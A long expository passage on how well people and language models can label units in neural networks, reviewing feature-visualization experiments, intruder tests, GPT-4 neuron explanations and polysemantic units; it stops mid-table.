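The advantage of the learned directions also needs qualifying. The method finds each direction from a recurring pattern in images that already activate the neuron, so the direction's top examples should look more uniform than the neuron's. Colin and colleagues checked both networks and found that the directions matter about as much to the network's decisions as the neurons do. But they kept only one direction out of ten for each neuron, so the 85.1% accuracy shows that people can recognise that one pattern, not that they know what else excites the neuron.

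## Predicting which part of an image matters to a unit

Picking out a new photograph that excites a unit (the recognition task) doesn't require knowing which part of the photograph matters. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this finer knowledge by offering the same photograph twice, with a different part covered each time. (A CNN, or convolutional neural network, is the kind of image network in which small filters sweep across the picture.)

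### One photograph with two different parts covered

The researchers started with a photograph that strongly activates a unit in Inception V1. They covered a square of 90 by 90 pixels, about 16% of the photograph, with the average colour of the pixels underneath. A program tried every position for the square and kept the two that left the unit's activation highest and lowest. Participants saw both versions below the original and had to choose the one that activates the unit more.

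The instructions included an easy, hand-made case to show participants the task. The synthetic examples showed bird-like shapes, and the photograph contained a bird, a dog and some water. One version of the photograph hid the bird and the other hid the dog, so the right choice was the version with the bird still visible.

Each participant belonged to one of five groups, which saw different examples:

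- nine synthetic images;
- the nine natural photographs that activate the unit most;
- five natural photographs and four synthetic images;
- natural photographs with everything blurred except the patch that matters most to the unit;
- no examples at all.

All the examples activate the unit strongly, so participants couldn't use weakly activating images to rule out answers, as they could in the recognition task.

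The experiment covered 18 randomly chosen units, with ten photographs for each. The main results use 250 of the 323 Mechanical Turk workers who took part, 50 in each group, all of whom passed every quality check. The paper's two first authors also did the whole test as experts. Workers who saw examples first practised in blocks of four easy trials, and could only continue after getting a whole block right. They then did 18 main trials mixed with three easy ones that checked their attention. Practice trials came with feedback but main trials didn't, which makes the main trials closer to Ana's situation than trials with the green frame after every answer.

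### What the examples added

| Examples | Online workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 67% | 69% |
| Natural | 67% | 73% |
| Natural and synthetic | 67% | 68% |
| Natural, blurred except for one patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

(The margins of error are 3 to 5 points. The paper's abstract gives 68% for synthetic images instead of 67%.)

Among the workers, only the group without examples differed significantly from the others. People learn something from examples about which part of an image matters, but in this experiment the examples raised their scores by only 6 or 7 points.

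People in Borowski and colleagues' laboratory recognised the right photograph 92% of the time. For a fairer comparison, the appendix to the 2021 paper describes how Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the recognition task online with 260 workers and nine of the same 18 units. The workers scored 84% with natural photographs and 65% with synthetic images.

The two tasks have different starting points, since people without examples score about 50% in the recognition task and 60% in this one. One way to allow for this is to suppose that the examples settle a share $s$ of the trials, and that people otherwise do as well as they would have done without examples. If $b$ is their accuracy without examples, then

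$$\text{accuracy} = b + (1-b)\,s$$

With natural photographs, $s$ is 0.68 in the recognition task but only about 0.18 when both choices show the same photograph. With synthetic images, it falls from 0.30 to 0.18. Natural photographs lose their large advantage, perhaps because much of it came from their resemblance to the right answer, which doesn't help when both choices come from one picture.

Carelessness probably doesn't explain the low scores. The experts, who had designed the task, scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the workers. Workers took about four seconds per trial without examples and six to nine seconds with them, so they seem to have studied the examples before choosing.

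Accuracy varied widely between units, which the averages don't show. It was close to chance or just above it for most units, but much higher for a few. One of the easy units seems to respond to yellow and black together, a combination visible in both its examples and its test photographs. For one unit in an early layer, people scored clearly below 50%, so whatever cue they used usually led them to the wrong answer.

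### Rules that ignore the unit

Workers without examples knew nothing about the unit and still got 60% right. Zimmermann and colleagues tried out four rules that such a person might follow:

| Choose the version in which... | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| the centre of the photograph is visible | 49% |
| the main object is visible | 63% |
| the hidden patch is more uniform, like a piece of sky | 63% |
| the hidden patch is less likely to attract people's gaze | 61% |

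Three of the researchers applied the main-object rule by hand. In 58 of the 180 trials they had little confidence in which version to choose, often because there was no main object, and they replaced those answers with random ones. In the remaining 122 trials, the rule must therefore have been right about 69% of the time:

$$\frac{0.63 \times 180 - 0.5 \times 58}{122} \approx 0.69$$

Such rules work because Inception V1 learned to classify objects, so the parts of a picture that contain an object tend to matter to its units. They also make 67% a much less impressive score, because someone who ignored the examples and always kept the main object in view would do only four points worse than the workers who saw nine examples.

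### Agreement among people who know nothing about the unit

The researchers also measured how often workers made the same choices, using kappa to correct for chance agreement. For each group, the table gives the average kappa between two workers, and between a worker and the rule based on where people look.

| Examples | Between two workers | Between a worker and the gaze rule |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.14 | 0.27 |
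| Natural | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Natural and synthetic | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Natural, blurred except for one patch | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| None | 0.28 | 0.32 |

Workers who saw no examples agreed with one another almost as much as those who saw natural photographs. Since they knew nothing about the unit, their agreement must come from the test photographs and from habits that people share, such as attending to the main object.

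Workers with synthetic images agreed half as much as workers without examples (0.14 against 0.28) but were right more often (67% against 60%). A researcher who judged the two conditions by agreement would have preferred the one without examples.

The highest value, 0.40, is between the natural-photograph group and a rule that doesn't depend on the unit. The workers in that group also shared something besides the rule, which could be knowledge of the unit or other habits. If they had shared only the rule, and had chosen each version about equally often, the kappa between two of them would have been about 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16, but it was 0.33.

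### Did examples raise confidence more than accuracy?

Workers rated their confidence in each choice on the same three-step scale as in the recognition task. Zimmermann and colleagues chart the ratings for all five groups, separately for right and wrong answers, but they give no numbers in the text and draw no conclusion from the ratings. The published results aren't enough to tell whether examples raised confidence more than accuracy.

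The confidence ratings are verbal steps, so we can't compare a rise in them with a gain of 7 points in accuracy. The groups also consisted of different people, who may have used the words differently. Only the workers with examples had to get a whole practice block right, which could have made them more confident regardless of what they learned from the examples.

If the groups with examples rated a larger share of their wrong answers "very confident" than the group without, this would suggest that examples make people surer even when they don't help. The researchers released their data, so anyone can make this comparison.

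The online version of the recognition task offers weak evidence of overconfidence. With synthetic images, the online workers seemed more confident than the laboratory participants, although they scored 65% and the laboratory participants scored 82%. The evidence is weak because each online worker saw only one kind of example, while the laboratory participants judged both and may have given synthetic images low confidence ratings because photographs felt so much easier.

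### The kind of image and the part that matters

A label usually names a part or property of the input, such as "dog's eye", and implies that this is what excites the unit. But nearly every photograph of a dog's eye also shows a dog's face, so people can correctly identify the kind of image that excites a unit without being able to tell which part of the image excites it. They would then score high on the recognition task and low on this one.

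Ana's list has the same problem. Three of her sentences about boats also mention a harbour, a sandbank and a tide, so the label "coasts" fits them just as well. More top examples might not help, because boats and coasts so often occur together. Changing one word at a time would be better. In "The ferry left the harbour an hour late", Ana could replace "ferry" with "bus", then restore it and replace "harbour" with "station". If the first change lowers the activation a lot and the second hardly at all, "boats" is the better label.

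In this experiment, synthetic images helped no more than photographs did, although proponents argue that synthetic images solve the problem by showing only what the unit responds to.

The result for the blurred photographs is harder to explain, because accuracy was only 66% even though the photographs showed people which patch mattered in each example. Perhaps people saw the patches but couldn't tell what they had in common. Or perhaps the task is too imprecise, and even someone who knew exactly what excites a unit would often choose wrongly.

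### What limits the scores

There are good reasons to doubt the task. The square always has the same size and shape, so it may cover only part of what excites the unit, or cover much else as well. If a unit responds to a texture that fills the whole photograph, hiding any 16% of the photograph has a similar effect, and knowing the correct label wouldn't help anyone choose between the two versions. The two squares can also overlap, which makes the versions more alike.

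Zimmermann and colleagues measured the difference in activation relative to the uncovered photograph:

$$d = \frac{a_{\text{high}} - a_{\text{low}}}{a_{\text{original}}}$$

Suppose the original photograph produces an activation of 10. If the two versions produce 9 and 8, $d$ is 0.1, and if they produce 9 and 3, it is 0.6. The value of $d$ varied widely, even though every photograph was among those that activate the unit most. People tended to do better when $d$ was larger, so some of the wrong answers probably come from pairs in which the choice of square barely changed the unit's activation.

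The experiment didn't test how well people would do if they knew the right label, so we can't tell how much of the shortfall comes from people not understanding the unit and how much from the coarseness of the square. Workers had to get four practice trials in a row right, but this shows only that the task is manageable for some units, because the researchers had hand-picked the easiest ones they could find.

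The 18 units also come from a single network, designed in 2014. The later recognition test on nine networks used photographs with no parts covered, so it can't show whether people are better at predicting which part of an image matters to a unit in newer networks.

### A later version of the task

Other researchers have since used the task to compare ways of making synthetic images. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method called MACO and used the task to test it. Any picture is a sum of waves of different widths, each with a strength and a position. MACO fixes the strengths at their average in natural photographs and adjusts only the positions. This keeps out the fine noise that older methods tend to produce on newer networks.

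The study used 19 output units from each of three networks: VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer. The meanings of output units are known because the network's designers assign each one a category, such as "peacock" or "broccoli", before training. In a pilot with 42 people, those who saw no examples were right 83% of the time. The square that least reduced the unit's activation often fell on the background, so people only had to keep the object visible. Fel and colleagues therefore moved that square onto another object or a different part of the same object.

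In the main experiment, 174 participants saw images made with MACO, images made with the older method from the 2021 experiment, or nothing. The older images didn't help significantly compared with seeing nothing. MACO images multiplied the odds of a right answer by 2 to 2.5, depending on whether the less important areas had been faded out. Doubling the odds would raise a person's score from 60% to 75%. The vision transformer was the hardest of the three networks to predict.

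Better pictures can teach people more about what excites a unit, and the small gains of 2021 may partly reflect the pictures then available. But Fel and colleagues tested units whose meaning a person can often guess by recognising a familiar object, which is easier than working out what excites a unit in the middle of a network. They also had no group with natural photographs, so we can't tell from the experiment whether MACO images are better than ordinary top examples. Participants clicked on their choice but didn't rate their confidence.

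*VITAL* (2025), which introduces another method for making synthetic images, also asks people to predict how covering part of an image affects a unit. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which recounts the MACO experiment, cautions against running such tests one neuron at a time, as the 2021 experiment did. If a neuron responds to several unrelated things, the nine examples may show one of them and the test photograph another, in which case studying the examples more carefully won't reveal which part of the photograph matters.

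## Language-model features: finding the odd text out and predicting from a written label

The experiments on predicting activations with photographs all used image networks. For language models, the closest equivalent is the intruder test, in which a person looks for the one text in a set that doesn't activate the unit. The test has a right answer and doesn't require anyone to write a label.

### Four texts that belong and one that doesn't

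In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) ran this test on SmolLM2, a small open language model with 135 million weights. They trained sparse autoencoders on four of its layers and tested about 14 features from each.

In each trial, the rater sees five texts of 32 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of a word). Four activate the feature, and the fifth, the intruder, activates some other feature instead. In the paper's illustration, the four texts contain quantities such as "10 tons of wheat", and the intruder is about a dog on a walk. Highlighting shows which tokens activate the feature, except in the intruder, where a program highlights tokens at random.

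The raters were right 65% of the time on average over 56 features, compared with 20% for guessing. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. When the four texts came from the strongest tenth of a feature's activations, the average rose to 78%. The published version, Paulo and Belrose (2026), covers 105 features and has almost the same average, 64%.

As in the two-choice task, apophenia can't produce a score so far above guessing. If raters guess whenever they don't recognise the intruder, they recognise it in about 56% of trials (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.56 ≈ 0.65). Someone who knew the answer in 56% of two-choice trials and guessed in the rest would score 78%, close to the 80% that online workers reached with natural photographs. But those photographs came from the extremes of each unit's range, so the strongest tenth is a fairer comparison. Its intruder score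 of 78% corresponds to 86% in the two-choice task by the same calculation.

Some features are easy to recognise from examples and others are nearly impossible, and these differences are mostly real. Raters saw only 10 to 20 trials for a typical feature, so luck affects each score. But if every feature had a true accuracy of 65% and 15 trials, only about 6% would score above 80% and about 0.3% below 30%. The actual shares were 33% and 14%.

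Paulo and Belrose did the ratings themselves. They knew much more about sparse autoencoders than most people, and they had an interest in the test working. But each trial had a right answer, so they couldn't just decide that a feature was meaningful. The program also switched between features at random and hid how strong the activations were.

Researchers in this field often serve as their own raters. Bolukbasi's group did so with BERT, and in the 2023 study of a single-layer network by Trenton Bricken and others at Anthropic, one author did the rating. With one rater, nobody can check whether a second person would have given similar ratings.

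Paulo and Belrose could make this check. On 40 features, with only three to five trials each, the correlation between the two raters' scores was 0.87, with a rough 95% range of 0.77 to 0.93. A high correlation means that the features one rater found easy were usually easy for the other too. Unlike kappa, it doesn't measure how often they gave the same answer, and it doesn't show that they noticed the same pattern. If the four texts that belong are about boats in harbours, Ana might look for the text without boats and Ben for the one that isn't about a coast, so both would find the intruder every time but write different labels.

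The highlighting could also make the test too easy. In a text that activates the feature, the highlighted token may be "tons" or "kg". In the intruder, it may be "was" or half of a longer word, because the program chose it at random. A rater could then spot the intruder by its haphazard highlights, without understanding what the other four texts share. Paulo and Belrose matched the number of highlighted tokens but not the kind. Every intruder activates some other feature, so they could have highlighted the tokens that activate that feature instead of random ones.

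### Weaker activations are harder to recognise

In each trial, the four texts that belong come from the same tenth of the feature's activations, so the test can measure how clear the pattern is at each level. Accuracy was up to 20 percentage points higher for the strongest tenth than for the weakest. Even for the weakest tenth, it was well above the 20% expected from guessing, and for the most recognisable features it was above 75% in every tenth.

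This decline makes a label based on top examples look better than it is. Suppose that 10,000 texts activate a feature. Ana's ten top examples are the top 0.1% of those, where the pattern is likely to be clearest. But her label is supposed to cover all 10,000, and 9,000 of them activate the feature less strongly than the top tenth do. If she does the intruder test on the top tenth, gets 78% right, and expects to do as well on the feature as a whole, she will be overconfident by about 13 percentage points. She can make this mistake even if every pattern she sees is real.

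Weakly activating texts might show the same pattern more faintly, or they might be about something else. Paulo and Belrose investigated this with a variant of the test in which all five texts activate the feature, but one comes from a different tenth. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, tried to pick out that text. If a feature had one meaning and were either on or off, strong and weak texts would look alike, and the model would be right about 20% of the time.

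The model was right 51% of the time when four texts came from the strongest tenth and the intruder from the weakest. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most features can't be both all-or-nothing and limited to one meaning. But when the four texts were weak and the intruder was strong, accuracy fell to about 13%, which is below chance. If a feature simply measured the intensity of one thing, the intruder should have been about equally easy to find in both cases. Perhaps the strong text looked like the most typical example of whatever the weak ones faintly shared, so the model chose a weak one instead.

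### Scoring a label by what it predicts

People taking the intruder test can see the examples, but a researcher who looks up a feature in somebody else's list may have only the label. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) tested how informative a label is by itself, using the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights.

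Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe how researchers ran 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL and took the 20 that activated a neuron most. GPT-4, a much larger model, read texts from this group along with the activation at each token and wrote a short label. A second copy of GPT-4 then received the label and other texts, without the activations, and predicted the activation at each token. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

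Here is an invented example with five words:

| | The | ferry | left | the | harbour | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual activation | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 3 | |
| Predicted from "boats" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.93 |
| Predicted from "coasts" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.13 |

The label "boats" scores well even though it misses the weaker response to "harbour". "Coasts" would fit Ana's list about as well as "boats", but predictions based on it put the activation on the wrong word. This method can therefore distinguish two labels that would look equally good to someone reading the list.

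Bills and colleagues also had contractors write labels as a human baseline. OpenAI, where the researchers worked, reported in 2023 that even GPT-4, then the best available language model, wrote worse labels than people did. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the data, describes the scores of both as low and gives an average of 0.15 for all the machine-written labels.

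A correlation of 0.15 means that the predictions account for about 2% (0.15 squared) of the variation in a neuron's activation. But OpenAI counted over 1,000 neurons, out of 307,200, whose labels scored at least 0.8. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that the labels of 5,203 neurons, under 2% of the total, account for more than half the variation.

A low score can have causes other than a bad label. The copy of GPT-4 that makes the predictions may misread a good label, and Atkinson and Feucht note that it was worse than people at this task. The neuron may also have no short description, for example because it is polysemantic.

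One experiment suggests that the neurons were a large part of the problem. Bills and colleagues searched one layer for directions that were easy to describe, adjusting each direction to bring its activations closer to the predictions from its label. These directions scored 0.718 on average, while neurons in the same layer scored 0.147. The comparison favours the directions, because the researchers adjusted them to raise this score. Still, GPT-4 wrote the labels and made the predictions in both cases, so the method can produce high scores when the unit is suitable.

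It's unclear whether people would still do better than automated methods. Atkinson and Feucht describe two later comparisons. In one, Chandan Singh, Aliyah Hsu and colleagues labelled directions in BERT automatically, and these labels scored higher than human ones. The score depends on texts that a language model writes from each label, so it may favour labels phrased the way a language model would phrase them. In the other, human judges compared labels for artificial image units whose correct meaning was known. They slightly preferred labels from MAIA, a program that runs its own experiments on a unit, to labels that people wrote with the same tools.

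### High scores for inaccurate labels

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) examined 300 of the roughly 1,700 top-scoring GPT-4 labels, those with a score of at least 0.8. They read each label as a strict claim that the neuron activates on everything the label covers and on nothing else.

To test the first half of the claim, they had another language model, GPT-3.5, list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and write a sentence containing each one. To test the second half, they searched a large collection of text for passages that activated the neuron and checked whether those passages fit the label. They also checked the test sentences by hand and found more than 95% valid.

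On average, a neuron activated in 64% of the cases that fitted its label, and only 50% of the cases in which it activated fitted the label. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" activated on Wednesday but not on Thursday, and also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

These labels were therefore both too broad and too narrow, covering things that didn't activate the neuron and leaving out things that did. The argument from top examples mainly predicts labels that are too narrow, so it explains only part of the error.

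The labels still did far better than labels paired with neurons at random. Huang and colleagues combined the two percentages into an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which ranges from 0 to 1. GPT-4's labels averaged 0.56, and the randomly paired labels averaged 0.00. The test is also demanding, because it counts any activation above zero, however weak. A label that is accurate for strong activations could score much lower because of weak ones.

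The score that Bills and colleagues used can miss such errors because of how they chose the texts. It uses ten texts for each neuron, five that activate it strongly and five random ones. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that activates only on "2000" and has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake can lower the score only if one of the texts mentions 2001. If one text in 1,000 does (an invented figure), the chance that at least one of the five random texts will is

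$$1 - 0.999^5 \approx 0.005$$

In the other 99.5% of tests, the label can get a perfect score even though half of what it covers is wrong. Among the 300 labels, those with higher scores were no more accurate under the stricter test (the correlation with F1 was −0.1). This is partly because all 300 scores were between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range weakens any correlation.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the network uses these neurons for the concepts in their labels. They gave it prompts such as "The year after 2023 is", replaced a neuron's value with the value it had on a different prompt, and checked whether the answer changed accordingly. They found no evidence that the network used the neurons in the way their labels suggested.

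GPT-4 wrote these labels, so the errors aren't direct evidence about people. But Ana would have the same difficulty, because she couldn't tell from a list of sentences that mention Wednesday whether Thursday also activates the neuron.

A test's design can also let a scorer do well without using the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found such a shortcut in the kind of test that Heap and colleagues used, in which a language model judges marked words by a feature's label. In texts that don't activate the feature, a program places the marks. For the GPT-2 features Chen examined, these texts had 3.6 marks on average, compared with 1.9 in texts that do activate the feature, so a scorer could use the number of marks to help tell them apart.

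A rule that only counts the marks got 97% right, and the language models that read the label got 84%. Both figures weight the two kinds of text equally. The rule had an unfair advantage, because Chen built into it the number of marks the program gives to texts that don't activate the feature. A version without this information got 90% right on 500 new features, still higher than the language models' 84%.

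The language models didn't seem to be counting marks, so their scores aren't necessarily inflated. But when a rule that doesn't use the label can score 90%, a score of 84% isn't evidence that the label is good. Chen found a similar problem in the data from Bills and colleagues, whose files list the five strongly activating texts first. On 400 neurons, predictions based only on this order had an average correlation of 0.227 with the actual activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions from the labels.

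Chen then built a fairer test from ordinary passages cut at random points, and used a different model to predict the activations. The average correlation was 0.33 with the correct labels and 0.01 when Chen shuffled the labels among the features. The labels therefore contain information about the features, even if the usual scores are a poor measure of how much.

### Texts that fit the pattern but don't activate the feature

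In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured a feature's sensitivity, which they define as the probability that it activates on texts similar to its activating examples.

For each feature, they collected 15 activating examples, ten from the top and five from the rest, with stronger activations more likely to be chosen. They gave these to GPT-4.1-mini and asked it for ten new texts of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activated it. A badly worded label can't lower this score because the method doesn't use labels. In early trials, adding an automatic label to the instructions made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

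The main results come from an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B. Most features had high sensitivity. Of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard automatic test of their labels, 82 (6%) activated on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 (2%) on a fifth or fewer. So a person who finds a clear pattern in a feature's examples will usually be right to expect most similar texts to activate it.

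The proportion could be different among all features, because Tian and colleagues kept only 2,061 of the 10,000 they had sampled. They dropped features that activated too rarely to supply 15 examples, and those that often stopped activating when the examples were cut to about 20 tokens. They acknowledge that this may favour simpler features.

The failures might also have been the language model's fault, if its texts weren't really similar. To check, human raters compared 102 texts with features' activating examples, without knowing where each text came from:

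| Source of the text | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real text that activates the feature | 24 | 83% "indistinguishable" from the examples |
| New text that failed to activate it | 62 | 79% "indistinguishable" |
| New text written for a different feature | 16 | all "weakly related" or "unrelated" |

The raters passed the random control in the last row. They didn't see similarity everywhere, so apophenia is a poor explanation for the 79%. But they could hardly tell texts that failed to activate a feature from texts that activated it.

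A rater who calls a text indistinguishable from the examples would presumably predict that it activates the feature. For 49 of the 62 texts, that prediction would have been wrong. Tian and colleagues chose texts that had failed, so this isn't a general error rate. It does show that a person who has only the examples can't detect some mistakes, however carefully they read. The raters didn't make explicit predictions or say how sure they were, so the study doesn't measure overconfidence.

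One known cause of such failures is feature absorption. If a sparse autoencoder has one feature for mathematics and another for algebra, the mathematics feature can stay off whenever the algebra feature is on, because this reduces the number of active features. Someone who labels the first feature "mathematics" will wrongly expect it to activate on algebra texts, and won't be able to discover the mistake from its activating examples. Tian and colleagues also found that average sensitivity fell as autoencoders got larger.

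### Rare concepts and mistaken raters

Labels usually describe something that is rare in ordinary inputs, so a single worker who says an input matches is usually wrong, as the calculation for lizards showed. More careful raters have the same problem.

Suppose that 1% of 10,000 texts are about boats, and that Ana judges any text correctly 95% of the time. She finds 95 of the 100 texts about boats. She also wrongly says that 495 of the other 9,900 texts, or 5%, are about boats. Only 95 of her 590 positive judgements, about 16%, are correct.

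If half the texts in a test were about boats, 95% of the same rater's positive judgements would be correct. The two-choice task has the same even split, since one of the two images always activates the unit strongly. Someone who does well at it may therefore overestimate how accurate their positive judgements will be on ordinary inputs, where most of them will be false.

These errors also lower a label's score. If a unit outputs 1 for every text about boats and 0 for everything else, the label "boats" is exactly right, and the correlation between the unit and the concept should be 1. But if a single rater who is right 95% of the time decides which texts are about boats, the expected correlation is only 0.38.

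Real raters can be much worse than this. The crowd study of image units by Oikarinen and colleagues first estimated the error rate at 13%, based on five units. The later version, *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026), raised the estimate to about 23%, based on nine Mechanical Turk workers judging 600 images for each of ten units.

At that rate, only about 3% of one worker's positive judgements would be correct for a concept found in 1% of images. If three workers all say yes and their errors are independent, about 27% of their shared positive judgements would be correct, compared with 75% under the earlier estimate.

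Oikarinen and colleagues can limit the effect of such errors by combining the workers' answers with an image-recognition program's estimate of whether the concept is present. They compared labels from five automatic methods for 100 units in each of two image networks. Three workers judged each of 180 images per label.

Even the best method's labels had an average correlation of only about 0.2 with the units' activations. Workers' mistakes are probably not the main reason, because the best method still averaged only 0.24 on one network and 0.30 on the other when the researchers used the image-recognition program alone.

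The best method was also the only one of the five designed to fit a unit's whole range of activations. Two others, which use large language models and focus on the images that activate a unit most, did no better than simpler methods. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute this partly to uneven quality and partly to overly specific labels, which described the top images well but not those that activated the unit less.

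## Units with several triggers: what a single label leaves out

Anthropic (2023) described a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. If Ana's ten top examples for it were mostly Korean, she would label it "Korean text". Her label would be true, but it would leave out the other three kinds of text the neuron responds to.

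Most labelling methods collect a single description per unit, so we can't tell from their results how much that description omits. We need raters who wrote down every pattern they saw to measure this.

### Raters who listed every pattern

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, collected such lists for a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia articles. They picked ten neurons at random from each layer, 160 out of 65,536 in total. They computed each neuron's activation on every prefix of every sentence in the training text, so "I love dogs" counted as three texts: "I", "I love" and "I love dogs". Many of the top 25 examples therefore end mid-sentence.

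Graduate students in language processing read the 25 texts, one student per neuron. They described every pattern that occurred in at least three texts, noted which texts contained it, and classified it as shallow (such as a repeated word) or semantic (a shared topic). A text could contain several patterns.

The students found at least one pattern for each of the 160 neurons, and an average of 3.6 per neuron. Depending on the layer, 65% to 80% of the texts contained at least one of these patterns, and the other 20% to 35% contained none. Layers 1 to 9 had mostly shallow patterns, and the later layers had more semantic ones.

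The paper prints all 25 texts for one neuron in layer 5. Twenty-one end in "press", including "It requires players to press", "At the post-match press" and one about a wrestling move called a Gorilla press. The student recorded the "press" ending as one pattern and "press/news related" as another. The second pattern covers four texts, three of which also end in "press". Two of the three texts that fit neither pattern end in "switched".

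Like Ana's tenancy agreements, those two could be a sign of a second facet or a coincidence. The minimum of three texts excluded them either way.

### What one label would have lost

If the student could have written only one label for this neuron, it would surely have been "ends with the word 'press'", which covers 21 texts. The second pattern adds only one more, so omitting it would barely reduce the label's coverage.

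Other neurons may be different. Suppose that 3.6 patterns cover 75% of a neuron's 25 texts, in equal shares and without overlapping. Each pattern then covers about five texts, and a label for one pattern would omit the 14 or so that fit the others. Geva and colleagues don't report how many texts each neuron's largest pattern covered, so we can't tell whether most neurons are closer to this case or to "press".

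The number of patterns also isn't the number of facets. The same word, "press", could account for both patterns in the layer 5 neuron. A rater who looks for topics can also mistake one trigger for several. For a neuron in layer 1, the paper quotes three texts on unrelated topics (a musician's artistic reasons, German military service and somebody coming off the substitutes' bench), but all three end in "substitutes".

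Some of the 3.6 patterns may be due to chance. Geva and colleagues required three texts because they thought random sentences would seldom reach that number, but they didn't check this with random sets. Three out of 25 is a much easier standard than the three out of ten in the BERT experiment. If 10% of all texts have a property, the chance that at least three share it is 7% in a random set of ten and 46% in a random set of 25. Chance could easily produce a loose topic shared by three texts, though not 21 texts that end in the same word.

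Because only one student labelled each neuron, we also can't measure agreement between students. The student who labelled the "press" neuron didn't mark a text about Bungie staff talking to the "gaming press" as news-related, but a second student might have.

An experiment on a larger sample supports the shallow patterns the students had found. Geva and colleagues took the top 50 texts for each of 1,600 neurons and removed the first word, the last word or a random one. Removing the last word changed the activation most. This effect was weaker in the later layers, where the students had found fewer patterns based on a final word.

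### How a facet drops out of a list

Suppose that tenancy agreements supply 10% of a unit's strong activations and boats supply the rest. Ana sees ten texts drawn at random from the strong ones. The probability that none of them is about renting is

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

and the probability that exactly one is

$$10 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^{9} \approx 0.39$$

Ana sees at most one such text 74% of the time. In the lists from Geva and colleagues, at least a fifth of the texts fitted no pattern, so one odd text in ten is normal and gives her little reason to investigate.

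A longer list helps a good deal:

| Texts in the list | None from the facet | At most one | Fewer than three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 74% | 93% |
| 25 | 7% | 27% | 54% |
| 60 | 0.2% | 1% | 5% |

With 25 texts and a minimum of three, a careful student would still fail to record this facet more than half the time.

The calculation makes Ana's odds look better than they are, because top examples aren't a random draw from the strong activations. Suppose that out of a million sentences, 10,000 are about boats and 10,000 are about renting. The unit's activations are normally distributed around 6 for boats, 4 for renting and 0 for everything else, each with a standard deviation of 1. Half of the sentences the unit clearly responds to are about renting, yet the top ten would almost certainly all be about boats. The top 100 would include a sentence about renting only about 7% of the time,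 and the top 1,000 would include about five.

In the extreme case, a facet never reaches the cut-off. If researchers keep only texts with an activation above 8 and no text about renting exceeds 7, their list will omit that facet, however long the list is. A facet will also be missing if the collection contains no text of that kind, which may partly explain why neuron 221 in BERT seemed to change meaning from one collection to the next.

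### Labels built from several concepts

Longer labels can recover more facets. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, wrote a program that joins concepts with "and", "or" and "not". They applied it to 512 units in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, an image network trained to recognise scenes.

They used pictures in which people had already marked, pixel by pixel, where each of 1,105 concepts appears. For each unit, they found the pixels where its activation was in the top 0.5%, and compared that area with the area that a label covers:

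$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{area in both}}{\text{area in either}}$$

The best labels with a single concept scored 0.059 on average. The program then extended them one concept at a time, keeping the ten best labels at each step. With up to ten concepts, the average rose by 68% to 0.099. If the two areas are the same size, the overlap grew from about 11% of each to about 18%. Some increase was inevitable, since the program could keep a shorter label if the longer ones were worse.

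The best single-concept label for unit 106 was "bullring", which scored 0.05. A longer label, which includes baseball fields, tennis courts, volleyball courts and other sports grounds but excludes football fields, scored 0.17. The short label was far too narrow rather than false. Many units also shared a short label. "Pool table" was the best single concept for 15 units and "house" for 12, whereas 97% of the labels with up to three concepts were unique.

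Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 random units and their ten-concept labels by hand. They judged that 69% of the units had learned a meaningful combination and that 31% were polysemantic, meaning that at least some of the concepts were unrelated.

Where to draw that line was partly a matter of judgement. In 28 of the 88 meaningful units, the concepts had no obvious connection in words. One unit's label, "cradle or autobus or fire escape", seems to list three facets, but the pictures all contain vertical rails. The program couldn't use "vertical rails" as a label because it wasn't among its 1,105 concepts. A person looking at the pictures, without a fixed vocabulary, could have labelled the unit correctly in a few words.

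In other units the concepts do seem unrelated, and missing one can have consequences. One unit that contributes to the prediction "clean room" also responds to ice and igloos. When Mu and Andreas pasted an igloo into a picture of a corridor, the network's answer changed from "corridor" to "clean room". Someone who had labelled the unit "clean rooms" would have had no reason to expect this change. It didn't happen in the other networks they tried, so it depends on this network's units.

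### Several labels for one unit

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* gives every unit five labels, one for each cluster of texts. It samples 1,000 texts from the top 1% of the unit's activations and clusters them, and a language model then labels each cluster from the 20 texts in it that activate the unit most strongly. A trigger that accounts for 10% of these top activations would contribute about 100 texts, so the sample would almost certainly include it, but the clustering could still merge it with a larger group.

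To test a label, a language model writes new texts that fit it. The score is the probability that one of these texts activates the unit more than an ordinary text does, so a useless label scores about 0.5. The results for neurons in GPT-2 XL were:

| Labels | Best of the five | Average of the five |
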